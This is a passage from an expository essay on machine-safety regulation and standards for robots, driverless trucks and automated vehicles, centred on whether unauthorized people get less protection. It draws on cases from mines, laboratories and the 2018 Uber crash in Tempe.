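Even the regulation's term "operator" depends on what people do. It covers anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a cleaner is an operator while wiping down the robot, even without a badge. The requirement that moving parts must not be able to start within someone's reach mentions only operators, but a broader requirement covers everyone. Whoever starts the machine must be able to make sure from the controls that no one is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start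 while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out or prevent the start, though this would do little for an intruder who is too injured to leave.

Manufacturers must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), contains the same duty. A worker who climbs the fence because the gate is on the far side of the cell is behaving predictably. Burglary is harder to call misuse, because a burglar is not using the robot. Under ISO 12100, however, designers must also consider other people whose exposure they can reasonably foresee, including visitors, members of the public and children. As in the law of negligence,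 much depends on what the designer could have expected.

A designer cannot disregard people merely because they mean harm. The regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard.

The regulation also ranks the methods of protection. The manufacturer must first design the danger out of the machine, then add guards and protective devices against any danger that remains, and only then tell users about the remaining risks. A sign reading "authorized personnel only" belongs at best to the last step. The manufacturer may not use it in place of a guard that the machine needs, whereas an English occupier can sometimes satisfy the duty to a trespasser with a warning.

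The regulation still allows unequal precaution. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an injury is and how severe it would be, so a designer may do less about a danger that hardly anyone will encounter. A precaution that helps only burglars will therefore rank low, as would one that helps only a technician who visits once in ten years, for the same reason.

### From the fence to the restart

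A real version of the warehouse cell would probably follow ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished cell. Manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways, but once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

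Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats a cell's protection as a series of safeguards that starts at the perimeter. Under the machinery regulation, fixed fence panels must require tools to open or remove, and guards must not be easy to bypass. The weak point is the conveyor opening, which must be big enough for a crate and is therefore big enough for a small child. The standard has an annex on protecting the points where material enters and leaves. A light curtain, which stops the robot when something interrupts its row of light beams, would react to every crate as well as to a child. Designers therefore use muting, which automatically suspends the curtain briefly while other sensors recognize a crate. A child who crawls in right behind a crate might get through during that time, so the designer has to keep it short.

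The gate has an interlock, a device that sends a stop command whenever the gate is not closed and prevents the robot from starting until it is. If a person could reach the arm before it stops, the gate also needs a lock that keeps it closed until the danger is over. The example at the beginning omitted the interlock, but the regulation requires one on a movable guard like this. The interlock responds to the gate's position, so the robot stops for a technician with a badge, a cleaner who follows the technician in, or a burglar who forces the gate open.

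The scanner covers people who enter without using the gate and people who are still inside when it closes. Its signal triggers a protective stop automatically, whereas an emergency stop requires someone to press a button.

Restarting a robot is dangerous when several people have entered its cell. Suppose the technician leaves and shuts the gate while the cleaner is still kneeling behind a pallet. If closing the gate restarted the robot, the arm could hit the cleaner. The regulation therefore generally requires someone to restart a machine deliberately, using a control. An automatic machine may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard. The current edition of ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, also has rules on how far reset and start buttons must be from the protected space, so that nobody inside can press one (ISO, 2024). The person at the button has to look into the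 cell first. If the pallet blocks the view, the scanner has to keep the robot still. The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent people from being shut inside a machine or, if that is not possible, to provide a way to call for help.

The programmer who told the robot to treat after-hours objects as fallen crates would break this chain. Under the regulation, protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", with no exception for intruders or the night shift. Manufacturers must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether an operator makes the change or the machine learns it. A robot that learned from months of false alarms to ignore movement after closing time would therefore be as unlawful as one with the programmer's rule.

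### How far away the robot must detect someone

A scanner protects people only if the robot can stop before they reach it. ISO 13855 tells engineers how to work out the distance. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from Pilz, a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S runs from the place of detection to the edge of the danger zone, so it leaves out the robot's own reach, unlike the sum in the earlier example. K is again the approach speed, still 1,600 millimetres per second for walking but 2,000 for a moving hand or arm. T is again the stopping time and includes a tolerance. Engineers who measure T on a new machine take the highest of ten results. DDS is how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z allows for problems such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

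Suppose the cell's scanner and controller need 0.1 seconds, the arm needs 0.35 seconds to stop, and the engineer adds a tolerance of 0.05. T is then 0.5 seconds. With the reaching allowance of 1,080 millimetres from the earlier example and an assumed 100 millimetres for Z,

S = (1,600 × 0.5) + 1,080 + 100 = 1,980 millimetres

The arm, gripper and crate can reach 2.5 metres from the robot's base, so the scanner has to cover about 4.5 metres in all.

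For a hand reaching through a light curtain, the engineer starts with the higher speed. If T is 0.25 seconds, DDS is 20 millimetres and Z is zero, the result is 520 millimetres. Because this is more than 500, the engineer may recalculate at walking speed. That gives 420 millimetres, but the engineer must then leave at least 500.

Mobile robots need an extra term because they also move towards the person. For example, a robot might travel at 1,000 millimetres per second, take 0.2 seconds to react and then brake at 2,000 millimetres per second squared. It would stop after 0.7 seconds, having moved 200 millimetres before braking and 250 while braking. In that time, a person walking towards it would cover 1,120 millimetres. The separation distance must therefore be at least 1,570 millimetres, before any allowance for reaching or measurement error.

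These formulas have no term for permission. An engineer who wanted a shorter distance for people without badges would have to assume, falsely, that they walk more slowly than other people or that the robot stops sooner for them. DGUV uses the same 1,600 millimetres per second for newer sensors that monitor a volume of space instead of a flat plane.

The safety distances in ISO 13855 are meant to protect people aged 14 and over, and they do not account for running, jumping or falling. A burglar running at four metres per second covers two metres while the robot arm is stopping, and reaches the edge of the danger zone just as the arm comes to rest, with no margin for an outstretched hand. The same is true of a technician who runs to catch a falling crate. A six-year-old is at greater risk, because a small child can fit through gaps and under beams that an adult could not. A designer who can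 foresee young children in the cell needs other data.

### Working inside the fence while the robot moves

Technicians sometimes have to stand near a moving robot, for example to teach it a new path by moving it from point to point. Permission does change what the machine may do in this situation. The machinery regulation requires a selector that someone can lock in each position, typically with a key. The manufacturer may instead use another method, such as a code, that limits certain functions to certain categories of operator. If a mode lets the robot move while the gate is open, the selector must do four things at once:

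- switch off all other modes;
- allow dangerous movement only while someone keeps holding a control;
- allow it only in conditions of reduced risk, without one movement setting off the next;
- make sure that nobody can start a dangerous movement by touching or blocking the machine's sensors.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions together, the manufacturer must provide other protection that keeps the work area safe.

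A technician teaching a robot usually holds an enabling device, a three-position switch on the handheld controller. The robot can move only while the technician keeps the switch in the middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard in a panic. The usual speed limit during teaching is 250 millimetres per second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it moves at most 125 millimetres at that speed, compared with up to a metre at two metres per second.

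The technician gives up the protection of a closed gate, but the robot moves slowly and stops when the technician releases a switch. The technician also knows from training where the arm is likely to go next. The robot would move slowly for a thief who stole the key too, because the mode limits its speed, but the thief would not have the training.

The cleaner who follows the technician inside has less protection than either of them. ISO 13855 describes a single control device, such as a button that someone must hold down, as protecting "only the person who actuates it". The technician's enabling device has the same problem. The technician will let go if they see the arm coming toward them, but may not notice it approaching the cleaner's back. The cleaner therefore depends on the speed limit and the technician's attention. The company could give everyone in the cell their own enabling device,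 but only if it knew they were there.

ISO 10218-2 also covers ways for people to share the robot's space without switching it to a teaching mode. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps its distance from people, slowing or stopping as they approach. With power and force limiting, it may touch them, but only below set limits on force and pressure. Neither method requires identifying anyone, so where the work can be slow or gentle enough, a company can let technicians work beside the robot without exempting them from its protections.

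### Driverless trucks and the people they expect

Factories and warehouses also use driverless trucks, a category that includes many mobile robots. ISO 3691-4 is the standard for these trucks. The final draft of its current edition, *Industrial trucks* (ISO, 2023), divides the space around them partly by who may enter.

| Zone | What it is | Whom the designer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | Any defined area where a truck works, which signs or floor markings may be enough to define | Depends on the site |
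| Operating hazard zone | A part of the operating zone where a person can be exposed to a hazard, such as a low clearance or a place where trucks transfer loads | Depends on the site |
| Restricted zone | An enclosed space intended to keep out unauthorized people | Authorized people |
| Confined zone | An enclosed space intended to keep out all people | Nobody |
| Public zone | A space open to people without training or instruction | Anyone, but the standard does not cover trucks meant to work here |

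Before someone counts as an "authorized person" under the standard, the company that uses the trucks must designate them and train them on the specific hazards. A visiting manager without this training would not qualify, even with a badge that opens every door in the building.

Trucks normally detect people in their path, but in some places they may run with this detection switched off. A truck that has to back up against a conveyor, for example, would stop short every time if its scanner treated the conveyor as a possible person. In other places, an enclosure may already keep people away. The machinery regulation requires autonomous mobile machines either to work in an enclosed zone whose edge has guards or protective devices, or to carry devices that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" in their vicinity that could create a risk. A truck that relies on detection must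 therefore detect a dog, even though a dog never has permission to be in a warehouse. If the risk assessment shows that one method is not enough, the manufacturer must use both.

If the entrance to a confined zone is an interlocked gate, the regulation requires a stop command to the trucks whenever the gate is not closed, whether or not a badge reader has recorded the opening. If the zone has a light curtain at its edge instead, the curtain reacts to anyone who crosses it. A system that stopped the trucks only after a valid badge had opened the gate would not comply, because the trucks would keep moving if a burglar forced the gate.

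But an interlocked gate does not detect every entry. Someone who climbs the fence never opens the gate, and someone who unscrews a fixed panel may not trigger anything, since the regulation requires that the panel can only be removed with tools but not that removing it sends a stop signal. Trucks without working detection will not react to either person. The case for switching detection off therefore depends on how hard it is to get in. A high fence with few openings may be good enough around a small automated store. For a large warehouse with a low fence and a history of people climbing it, the risk assessment should require the trucks to detect people as well.

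The designer may assume that a confined zone is empty because a barrier keeps people out. A painted line with a "no entry" sign doesn't justify that assumption, even if it forbids entry just as strictly. The standard accepts signs and floor markings for defining an operating zone, but it requires restricted and confined zones to be enclosed.

### Whether training can reduce protection

Roughly, these rules let training relax the protection of people who have permission, but only in addition to other safety measures. A trained technician may enter while the robot moves because the slower speed and the enabling device make up for the open gate, and because training makes a person better at avoiding the remaining danger. A company could not satisfy the regulation by training its technicians and then letting them stand beside an arm at full speed.

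None of these rules lets a robot or truck that has detected someone do less to protect that person because they are unauthorized. But unauthorized people can still end up less protected, because the rules relax protection for a whole operating mode or zone, and this applies to everyone inside. Suppose trucks in a restricted zone pass closer to people than they would elsewhere, because everyone allowed in knows where to stand. A lost visitor who gets in is in more danger than the workers, because the trucks pass just as close and the visitor doesn't know where to stand.

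A confined zone is the hardest case for the summary. Nobody is allowed inside while the trucks are running, and the trucks may be unable to detect people. Defenders of this arrangement can fairly say that the fence protects people, as long as it works. But trucks that can't detect people will respond to neither a burglar nor a technician who gets inside, so the design satisfies equal response only trivially.

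The rules better fit a more modest principle. A designer may reduce one protection for trained people if other measures replace it, but must then also keep untrained people out or make the place safe enough for those who get in anyway. In teaching mode, this means the technician should check that nobody has followed them inside. In a restricted zone, it is a reason to leave the trucks' detection on even though everyone authorized to be there knows the hazards.

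### Places open to the public

The scope of the standards also depends on who is permitted to be present. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, explains that the ISO 10218 series covers workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults. Part 2 still gives other people some protection, because it requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse.

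Part 2 does not apply to service robots to which the public has access, consumer products, or robots for healthcare, law enforcement or the military. ISO 3691-4 excludes trucks intended for public zones and the hazards of operating on public roads. For public zones it refers readers to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots. These limits have good technical reasons, since a supermarket cannot train its customers or fence off its aisles. As a result, the best-known industrial standards give the least guidance for places where a machine has the least information about the people around it.

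The machinery regulation has wider scope. It covers machines for both consumers and professionals and has no general exception for public places, so a robot that cleans a shopping centre still has to protect every exposed person. The manufacturer has to show this through a risk assessment, using other standards where they exist. The regulation excludes most road vehicles and machines specially designed for the police or the military. It would normally still cover a private company's patrol robot, even though the robot's purpose is to find people who have no permission to be there.

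Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because many of them have to keep moving to stay upright. A conventional robot arm becomes safe when it stops and its motors lose power, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person it stopped to protect. The regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn in use, and it allows a stop that leaves the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. But ISO 13855 does not cover gravity falls, so designers cannot use its formula to work out how much room to leave for a robot 1.7 metres tall that topples towards someone. By 2025 ISO had begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that actively keep their balance, but it also covers industrial robots. A humanoid that carries boxes from a stockroom into a shop would move from a place with working adults to one with toddlers.

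Many newer robots also use machine learning to recognize people. The regulation requires a special conformity assessment for safety components whose behaviour continues to evolve through machine learning. According to EUROGIP, the July 2026 amendment moves the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems in machinery into the machinery regulation. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to write them in. Until then, the regulation's existing safety requirements apply to a learned detector on a mobile robot. If the manufacturer relies on that detector for protection, the detector has to detect any human who could be at risk. A manufacturer that trained it only on pictures of adults in work clothes would have trouble showing that it can detect a crawling child.

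## Access records used in place of detecting people

A gate interlock stops the robot when someone enters the cell, but somebody later has to decide that the cell is empty and restart the robot. In a large cell, the person at the control panel may not be able to see every corner, and scanners may not cover the whole floor. Some companies therefore keep a record of who is inside and allow a restart when the record is empty. An empty record shows that nobody is inside only if everyone who enters is added to it and stays on it until they leave.

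An access record can list someone who has left the robot's cell or omit someone who is inside. If a technician goes home without signing out, the robot stays still needlessly and the company loses production. If a cleaner enters without signing in, the robot may start with the cleaner inside. Needless stops can also put people in danger, because they tempt staff to clear entries by hand, and someone may clear the entry of a person who is still in the cell.

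Mines that run driverless machines rely on the same reasoning. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that underground operators have started automated machines in a supposedly isolated area while people were at another working face. At one surface mine, drivers of light vehicles had to lock an area in the software to keep driverless trucks out, and the trucks drove in when drivers forgot to do so.

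### Signing in to a robot cell

The Pilz product manual *Maintenance safeguarding system Key-in-Pocket* describes an electronic sign-in list that keeps a fenced machine from restarting. If the warehouse cell had this system and a lockable gate, the technician would use it as follows.

1. The technician places a personal radio key on a reader outside the gate, which checks that the key has the necessary permission.
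2. Within 60 seconds, the technician presses a button for at least half a second. The safety controller adds the key's security ID and serial number to the list.
3. The technician presses a second button. The controller puts the robot into a safe state and unlocks the gate.
4. The technician takes the key and goes in to work. Anyone else who enters is supposed to sign in the same way.
5. After leaving, the technician closes the gate, puts the key back on the reader, locks the gate with one button and signs out with the other.

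Someone can then start the robot from the control panel, but only if the list is empty and every gate is closed and locked. If the controller has lost power, a person must first sign in and out again to confirm the state of the system.

This is much better than the badge reader in the original example, which recorded one entry and no exits. It also keeps control with the people at risk, because the technician carries the key and a colleague outside cannot easily sign them out.

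### What the list can miss

The list records keys, so it accounts for everyone inside only if each person signs in with their own key. Pilz warns that serious injury or death may result if the gate can open before someone has signed in, or if the company has not trained everyone to sign in before entering. The lock can require a sign-in from whoever opens the gate, but not from a cleaner who follows a technician through, because one sign-in opens the gate for both of them.

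The cleaner may not be able to sign in, because the key reader accepts only keys with a valid permission. A person without one stays off the list however careful they are. The list also holds only 20 or 21 keys, depending on the controller, and once it is full nobody else can sign in. In both cases the gate may already be open. The system therefore protects people with permission better than people without it, although nobody designed it to.

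Manual deletion creates another gap. People sometimes lose their keys or forget to sign out, so the machine cannot start even though the cell is empty. An authorized person can sign in, press a button to delete the list and sign out. According to the manual, this "must not be a routine action", and the company must have its own procedure for making sure that nobody is in the danger zone afterwards. Suppose the list shows one contractor at two in the morning, and he or she does not answer the phone. The supervisor may reasonably guess that the contractor went home with the key, but the contractor could be lying injured behind the conveyor.

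The manual describes a blind spot check for places that nobody can see from any gate or control station. The company installs a button in each blind spot. When only one key remains on the list, its holder must go to the blind spot, look for people, press the button and leave within a time limit. Otherwise the holder cannot sign out and the machine cannot start. If there are several blind spots, the company may have to set the order of the checks so that nobody is missed between them.

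This check protects the cleaner better than the list does, because someone who looks behind a pallet can find a person who never signed in. However, a button press doesn't show how carefully anyone looked, and a tired technician at the end of a shift may press it after a glance.

The manual describes these limits more openly than Pilz's publicity does. Pilz (2022) announced at the product's launch that "tampering and misuse are excluded". The manual leaves training, inspection and the procedure after a deletion to the company that uses the system.

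### Twenty uncounted people a year

Suppose, using invented figures, that people enter the danger zones of a large plant 10,000 times a year, and 1 entry in 500 goes unrecorded because someone follows a colleague in or forgets to sign in. The access records would then miss 20 entries a year.

The electronics are far more reliable than that. Engineers grade safety controls by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e, based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, according to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Level d, the highest that Key-in-Pocket can reach, covers probabilities from one in ten million up to one in a million. Even running continuously, controls at this level should fail dangerously less than once in 114 years on average. The manual's worked example gives a lower probability, about six in 100 million per hour.

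| Event | Expected number per year |
|---|---|
| Dangerous failure of the electronics, upper limit of level d | 0.009 |
| Dangerous failure of the electronics, Pilz's worked example | 0.0005 |
| Someone enters without a record (invented) | 20 |
| Someone without a record is still inside when the list becomes empty (invented: 1 in 10) | 2 |

The comparison is rough. A dangerous failure of the electronics could leave everyone on the list unprotected, while an unrecorded entry usually affects one person, who will probably leave before anyone restarts the machine. The figure in the last row allows for this and is still more than 200 times the limit for the electronics.

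Upgrading the controller from level d to level e would reduce the upper limit for the electronics tenfold, but 20 people would still be uncounted. Pilz's calculation assumes people press the sign-in button 11,000 times a year, but it uses that figure only to estimate how soon the button will wear out, so someone who walks past without pressing it does not affect the result.

IFA points out that safety controls reduce risk only if the designer has defined the safety function correctly. The engineers here have rated the system for blocking a restart while a key is on the list, but the people in the cell need it to block a restart while anyone is inside. A certificate for the electronics shows how reliably the system responds to the list. The company has to find out for itself how often the list is wrong about whether someone is inside.

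### Searching before a restart

Older ways of protecting maintenance workers also use records, but they add a search. In the United States, workers who repair a machine put their own padlocks on its power switch, so the locks show who is still working. The rules summarized in *Lockout/Tagout*, from the workplace safety regulator OSHA, require someone to search the work area before the locks come off and check that all employees are clear or safely positioned. Each worker must then remove their own lock. The search rule mentions only employees, but a proper search will also find visitors and intruders.

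In a trapped-key system, the mechanical key that opens the gate must be back in its lock before the machine can run. *Principles for the testing and certification of Trapped key interlocking systems* (2025), from the German test body BG ETEM, requires manufacturers to tell users that they need personal keys or a comparable measure wherever people could become trapped in a danger area. Manufacturers must also warn that spare keys make the protection easy to defeat.

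Physics laboratories search rooms before letting in dangerous beams. A design by Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York requires one person to walk through each experimental station and visit "search boxes" placed so that the searcher sees or reaches every part of it. The door then locks, and a light and a sound warn anyone the searcher missed for about 20 to 30 seconds, so that they can get out or raise the alarm.

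A hurried search can still fail, as happened at JLab, a physics laboratory in Virginia. A researcher followed laser staff into a room to use his computer. After the staff left, an operator made a minimal search and missed him. He did not hear the search alert, and when he heard the warning that the laser was about to start, the exit button no longer unlocked the door. Laser operations began with him inside. He flicked the room lights on and off until the operator noticed and pressed the emergency stop, which released the door. The laboratory had not required him to take any training specific to that room.

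### An excavator missing from the map

Surface mines keep a different kind of record, a live map of the positions that vehicles transmit. *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (NSW Resources Regulator, 2019) describes how, on May 27, 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator that was missing from the mine's map.

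Three bulldozers were pushing rock and soil along parallel lanes, called slots, in a zone about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide. A trainee supervised all three from a control trailer, with instruction from an experienced operator. The excavator was clearing loose material from the rock wall behind the slots. It was allowed to be there because the mine had assigned it to the bulldozer team for that shift and its operator was experienced in the work.

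The mine used two tracking systems, Caterpillar's MineStar and Leica's MineOPS. The excavator had no MineStar unit, and its MineOPS unit was not working because a sensor on the boom was damaged. As a result, neither the bulldozers' control system nor the trainee could locate the excavator. Even a working MineOPS unit could not have stopped a vehicle, because the system only raised an alarm when a vehicle crossed the edge of the zone.

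Other protections had also failed. A bank of earth was supposed to separate the excavator from the bulldozers, but it was missing behind slot 16, and supervisors had not noticed. After lunch, the excavator's operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer, but nobody mentioned where each bulldozer was. The operator believed that all three had moved to the southern end of the zone, and piles of excavated material hid the one that had not. The trainee was looking into a fault on another bulldozer, so the camera views from the one in slot 16 appeared only in a small panel at the side of the screen.

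At about 1:40 p.m. the excavator moved past the end of the bank and into slot 16 while the bulldozer was reversing along that slot. The bulldozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the rock wall, then hit it several more times as it kept reversing towards its programmed coordinates. The excavator's operator tried to radio for help, but the channel was busy. The bulldozer lost traction, and after five seconds its control system registered a fault and stopped it, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The operator was unhurt but needed help to get down because the collision had damaged the ladder.

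The Wilpinjong mine relied on vehicles to report their positions, and this endangered a permitted worker doing an assigned job. Nobody there had decided to take less care around intruders. After the collision, the bulldozer stopped only because its tracks were slipping.

The mine had judged in an earlier risk assessment that collision avoidance for crewed vehicles was not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it fitted a collision avoidance system to the excavator. The system now sets off an alert when a bulldozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre and stops the bulldozer at 20 metres. Everyone who enters the zone must also carry a portable device that can stop every bulldozer within 400 metres, for any reason, so a worker could use it to protect a stranger who has no device.

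These are improvements, but the mine also stopped requiring earth banks inside the zone and made the tracking and stop systems its main protection. A bank obstructs any vehicle, with or without a working transmitter. The bank had proved unreliable because the bulldozers moved so often, but the tracking had also failed that same afternoon. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that unescorted vehicles without tracking equipment have driven into active zones at other surface mines. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), a later fact sheet, lists separating people from machines and detecting what is nearby as distinct critical controls, which suggests that a mine should not drop one because it has the other.

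### Two trucks that started moving

The record at Wilpinjong was incomplete from the start of the shift, but in a near miss in Western Australia, staff removed an entry while people were depending on it. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes the incident, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues date to December 29, 2019.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, and two driverless haul trucks had stopped. Staff thought the trucks had lost contact with the control system, so they sent two operators to drive them away by hand. The trucks were still connected, but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the system was projecting a "safety bubble" that held the trucks in place.

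Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The bubble existed because of a vehicle and had protected the operators only by luck. The system did not account for two people on foot, so deactivating the vehicle had the same effect as deleting a sign-in list with people still in the cell.

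WorkSafe WA found several other causes. The operators had not looked at the lights that showed each truck's mode, staff could override functions that the designers meant as critical safety controls, and the trucks "did not detect a person about to board". The report requires actions on procedures, training, communications and clearly recognizable safe states, but it does not require making the trucks detect people on foot. Better procedures would help trained operators but would not protect a lost visitor standing in front of a truck.

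### Tags and vests

Wearable tags tie the record more closely to a person's location. In American coal mines, some tags work with a continuous mining machine, a large machine that cuts coal while its operator steers it by remote control. Generators on the machine produce electromagnetic fields. The tag measures these fields and sends back a radio signal, which the system uses to locate the tag. If the tag enters an outer zone, lights flash and the tag beeps. If it enters an inner zone, the machine can no longer drive or swing its conveyor tail. A federal rule from the US mine safety regulator (MSHA, 2015) requires mines that use such a system to provide a tag for each miner on the working section.

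On March 5, 2026, a machine of this type crushed its 32-year-old operator against the wall of an Illinois mine. According to MSHA's *March 5, 2026 Fatality* (2026), the operator had more than six years of mining experience and the required training, but was not wearing the tag. Investigators recreated the situation with the tag in its proper place, and the machine stopped before reaching it every time. They concluded that the system would have saved the operator if the operator had been wearing the tag.

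The electronics worked as their makers intended but failed to protect the machine's own operator. There have been other such cases. MSHA found that a miner who died in January 2022 had not worn the tag as the manufacturer recommended. After a death in January 2016, it found that the mine had not given the operator any means of attaching the tag securely.

A foreman had seen the Illinois operator without the tag a week before the accident and had only given a verbal warning. Foremen there must now check twice a shift that each operator is wearing a tag at chest height on a high-visibility vest. These checks make the tag more reliable, but they don't protect people the mine never gave a tag. Those people depend on the rule that everyone stays out of the area around a moving machine, and on the operator noticing when somebody breaks it.

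Warehouse vests such as Amazon's raise the same problem. They give the robots early warning of a technician who has to walk among them. The cleaner, the child and the burglar have no vest, so they need other protection, such as a fence whose gates stop the robots or sensors on the robots themselves. With these in place, the vest is an extra precaution for the people who work near the robots most often. If a company removes these protections because "everyone on the floor wears a vest", a worker who leaves a vest in the locker is in as much danger as the burglar.

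### What position records are good for

Tags and position records have an advantage over scanners and cameras, which need a clear line of sight. A pallet blocks a laser scanner's beam, and thick dust can block it too or make the machine stop unnecessarily. Radio signals and magnetic fields can often reach a tag behind a stack of crates or around the corner of a tunnel. A sign-in list can keep a robot still while a technician works inside another machine, where no scanner would detect them.

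Position records can also give a heavy vehicle more time to stop. In August 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver collided at a mine in Western Australia. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not stop in time, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The cart's driver had minor injuries. If the system had compared the two routes earlier, it could have slowed the truck before the truck's sensors registered the cart. Position records help only if a machine or a person acts on them in time, however. The cart already had a screen that displayed the truck's path, but its driver was still not fully aware of where the truck was going.

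Automated mines have a good safety record overall. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite an analysis of BHP's Jimblebar mine, where truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. That is strong evidence for automating the trucks, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from tracking vehicles, and other things may have changed in those years. The same researchers examined 53 incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver strayed into a truck's path and made it brake, and seven of those 18 ended in a collision.

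Scanners and tags tend to miss different people, which is a good reason to use both.

| Person near the machine | Tag system alone | Scanner alone |
|---|---|---|
| Technician with a tag, in the open | Stops | Stops |
| Technician with a tag, behind a pallet | Stops | Does not react |
| Technician whose tag is in a locker, in the open | Does not react | Stops |
| Burglar in the open | Does not react | Stops |
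| Burglar behind a pallet | Does not react | Does not react |

A machine that uses both methods should stop if either the tag system or the scanner gives it a reason to, and should start only if the list is empty and a sensor or a search has also found nobody. Used this way, the record adds protection, and an error in it can at most reduce production. If an empty list is enough for the machine to start, or a missing tag is enough for it to ignore what its scanner has registered, the record has replaced detection, and a missing entry can lead to an injury.

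In the invented plant, two people a year were still inside without a record when the list became empty. A search that finds 19 out of 20 of them reduces this to 0.1 a year, and scanners that detect nine out of ten of the rest reduce it to 0.01, which is close to the limit for the electronics. But this assumes that the scanners detect people the searcher missed as reliably as anyone else. A person lying behind a pallet is hard for both to find, so the true figure would probably be higher. That is a reason to move the pallets, sound a warning before the robot starts, and put a stop button within reach of anyone still inside.

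## Automated vehicles and people who break the rules of the road

Traffic law grants permission by place and time, not by identity. A pedestrian may cross at the corner but not halfway down the block, and may cross now but not in ten seconds. A driverless car has much of this information, because its map includes the crosswalks and its cameras can recognize a red light. Its designers can use the information to predict where people will go, to decide when the car should give way, and to decide whom it should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. A good reason for using legal status in prediction may not justify using it in the other two decisions.

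### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A Volvo that Uber was testing hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was driving itself, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

Arizona law required Herzberg to use a crosswalk on that stretch and to yield to vehicles if she crossed anywhere else. It also required drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway, including one who had a duty to yield.

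The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

Uber's software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then usually gave the object a goal that suited its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. If the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software assumed they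 would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classed Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
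| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she had walked too far for that plan to work, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

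The car still did not brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars swerve or brake violently, so it had programmed them to wait one second in every emergency, a delay called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real, and the employee had a chance to take over, but no alarm sounded when the second began. When it ended, the car would brake up to its permitted limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. By then it was too late to prevent this collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

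The delay was a bad design, but removing it would not have been enough to prevent the crash. Uber also limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. A rough calculation suggests that, even with no delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at 32 to 35 mph.

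### How much the missing crosswalk mattered

The common summary of the crash, that Uber's car could not recognize jaywalkers (people who cross where or when traffic rules forbid it), is partly right. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. The investigators attributed the software's failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. If they were right, the car's classification of her depended on a map of where people are allowed to cross, used as a proxy for where they actually cross.

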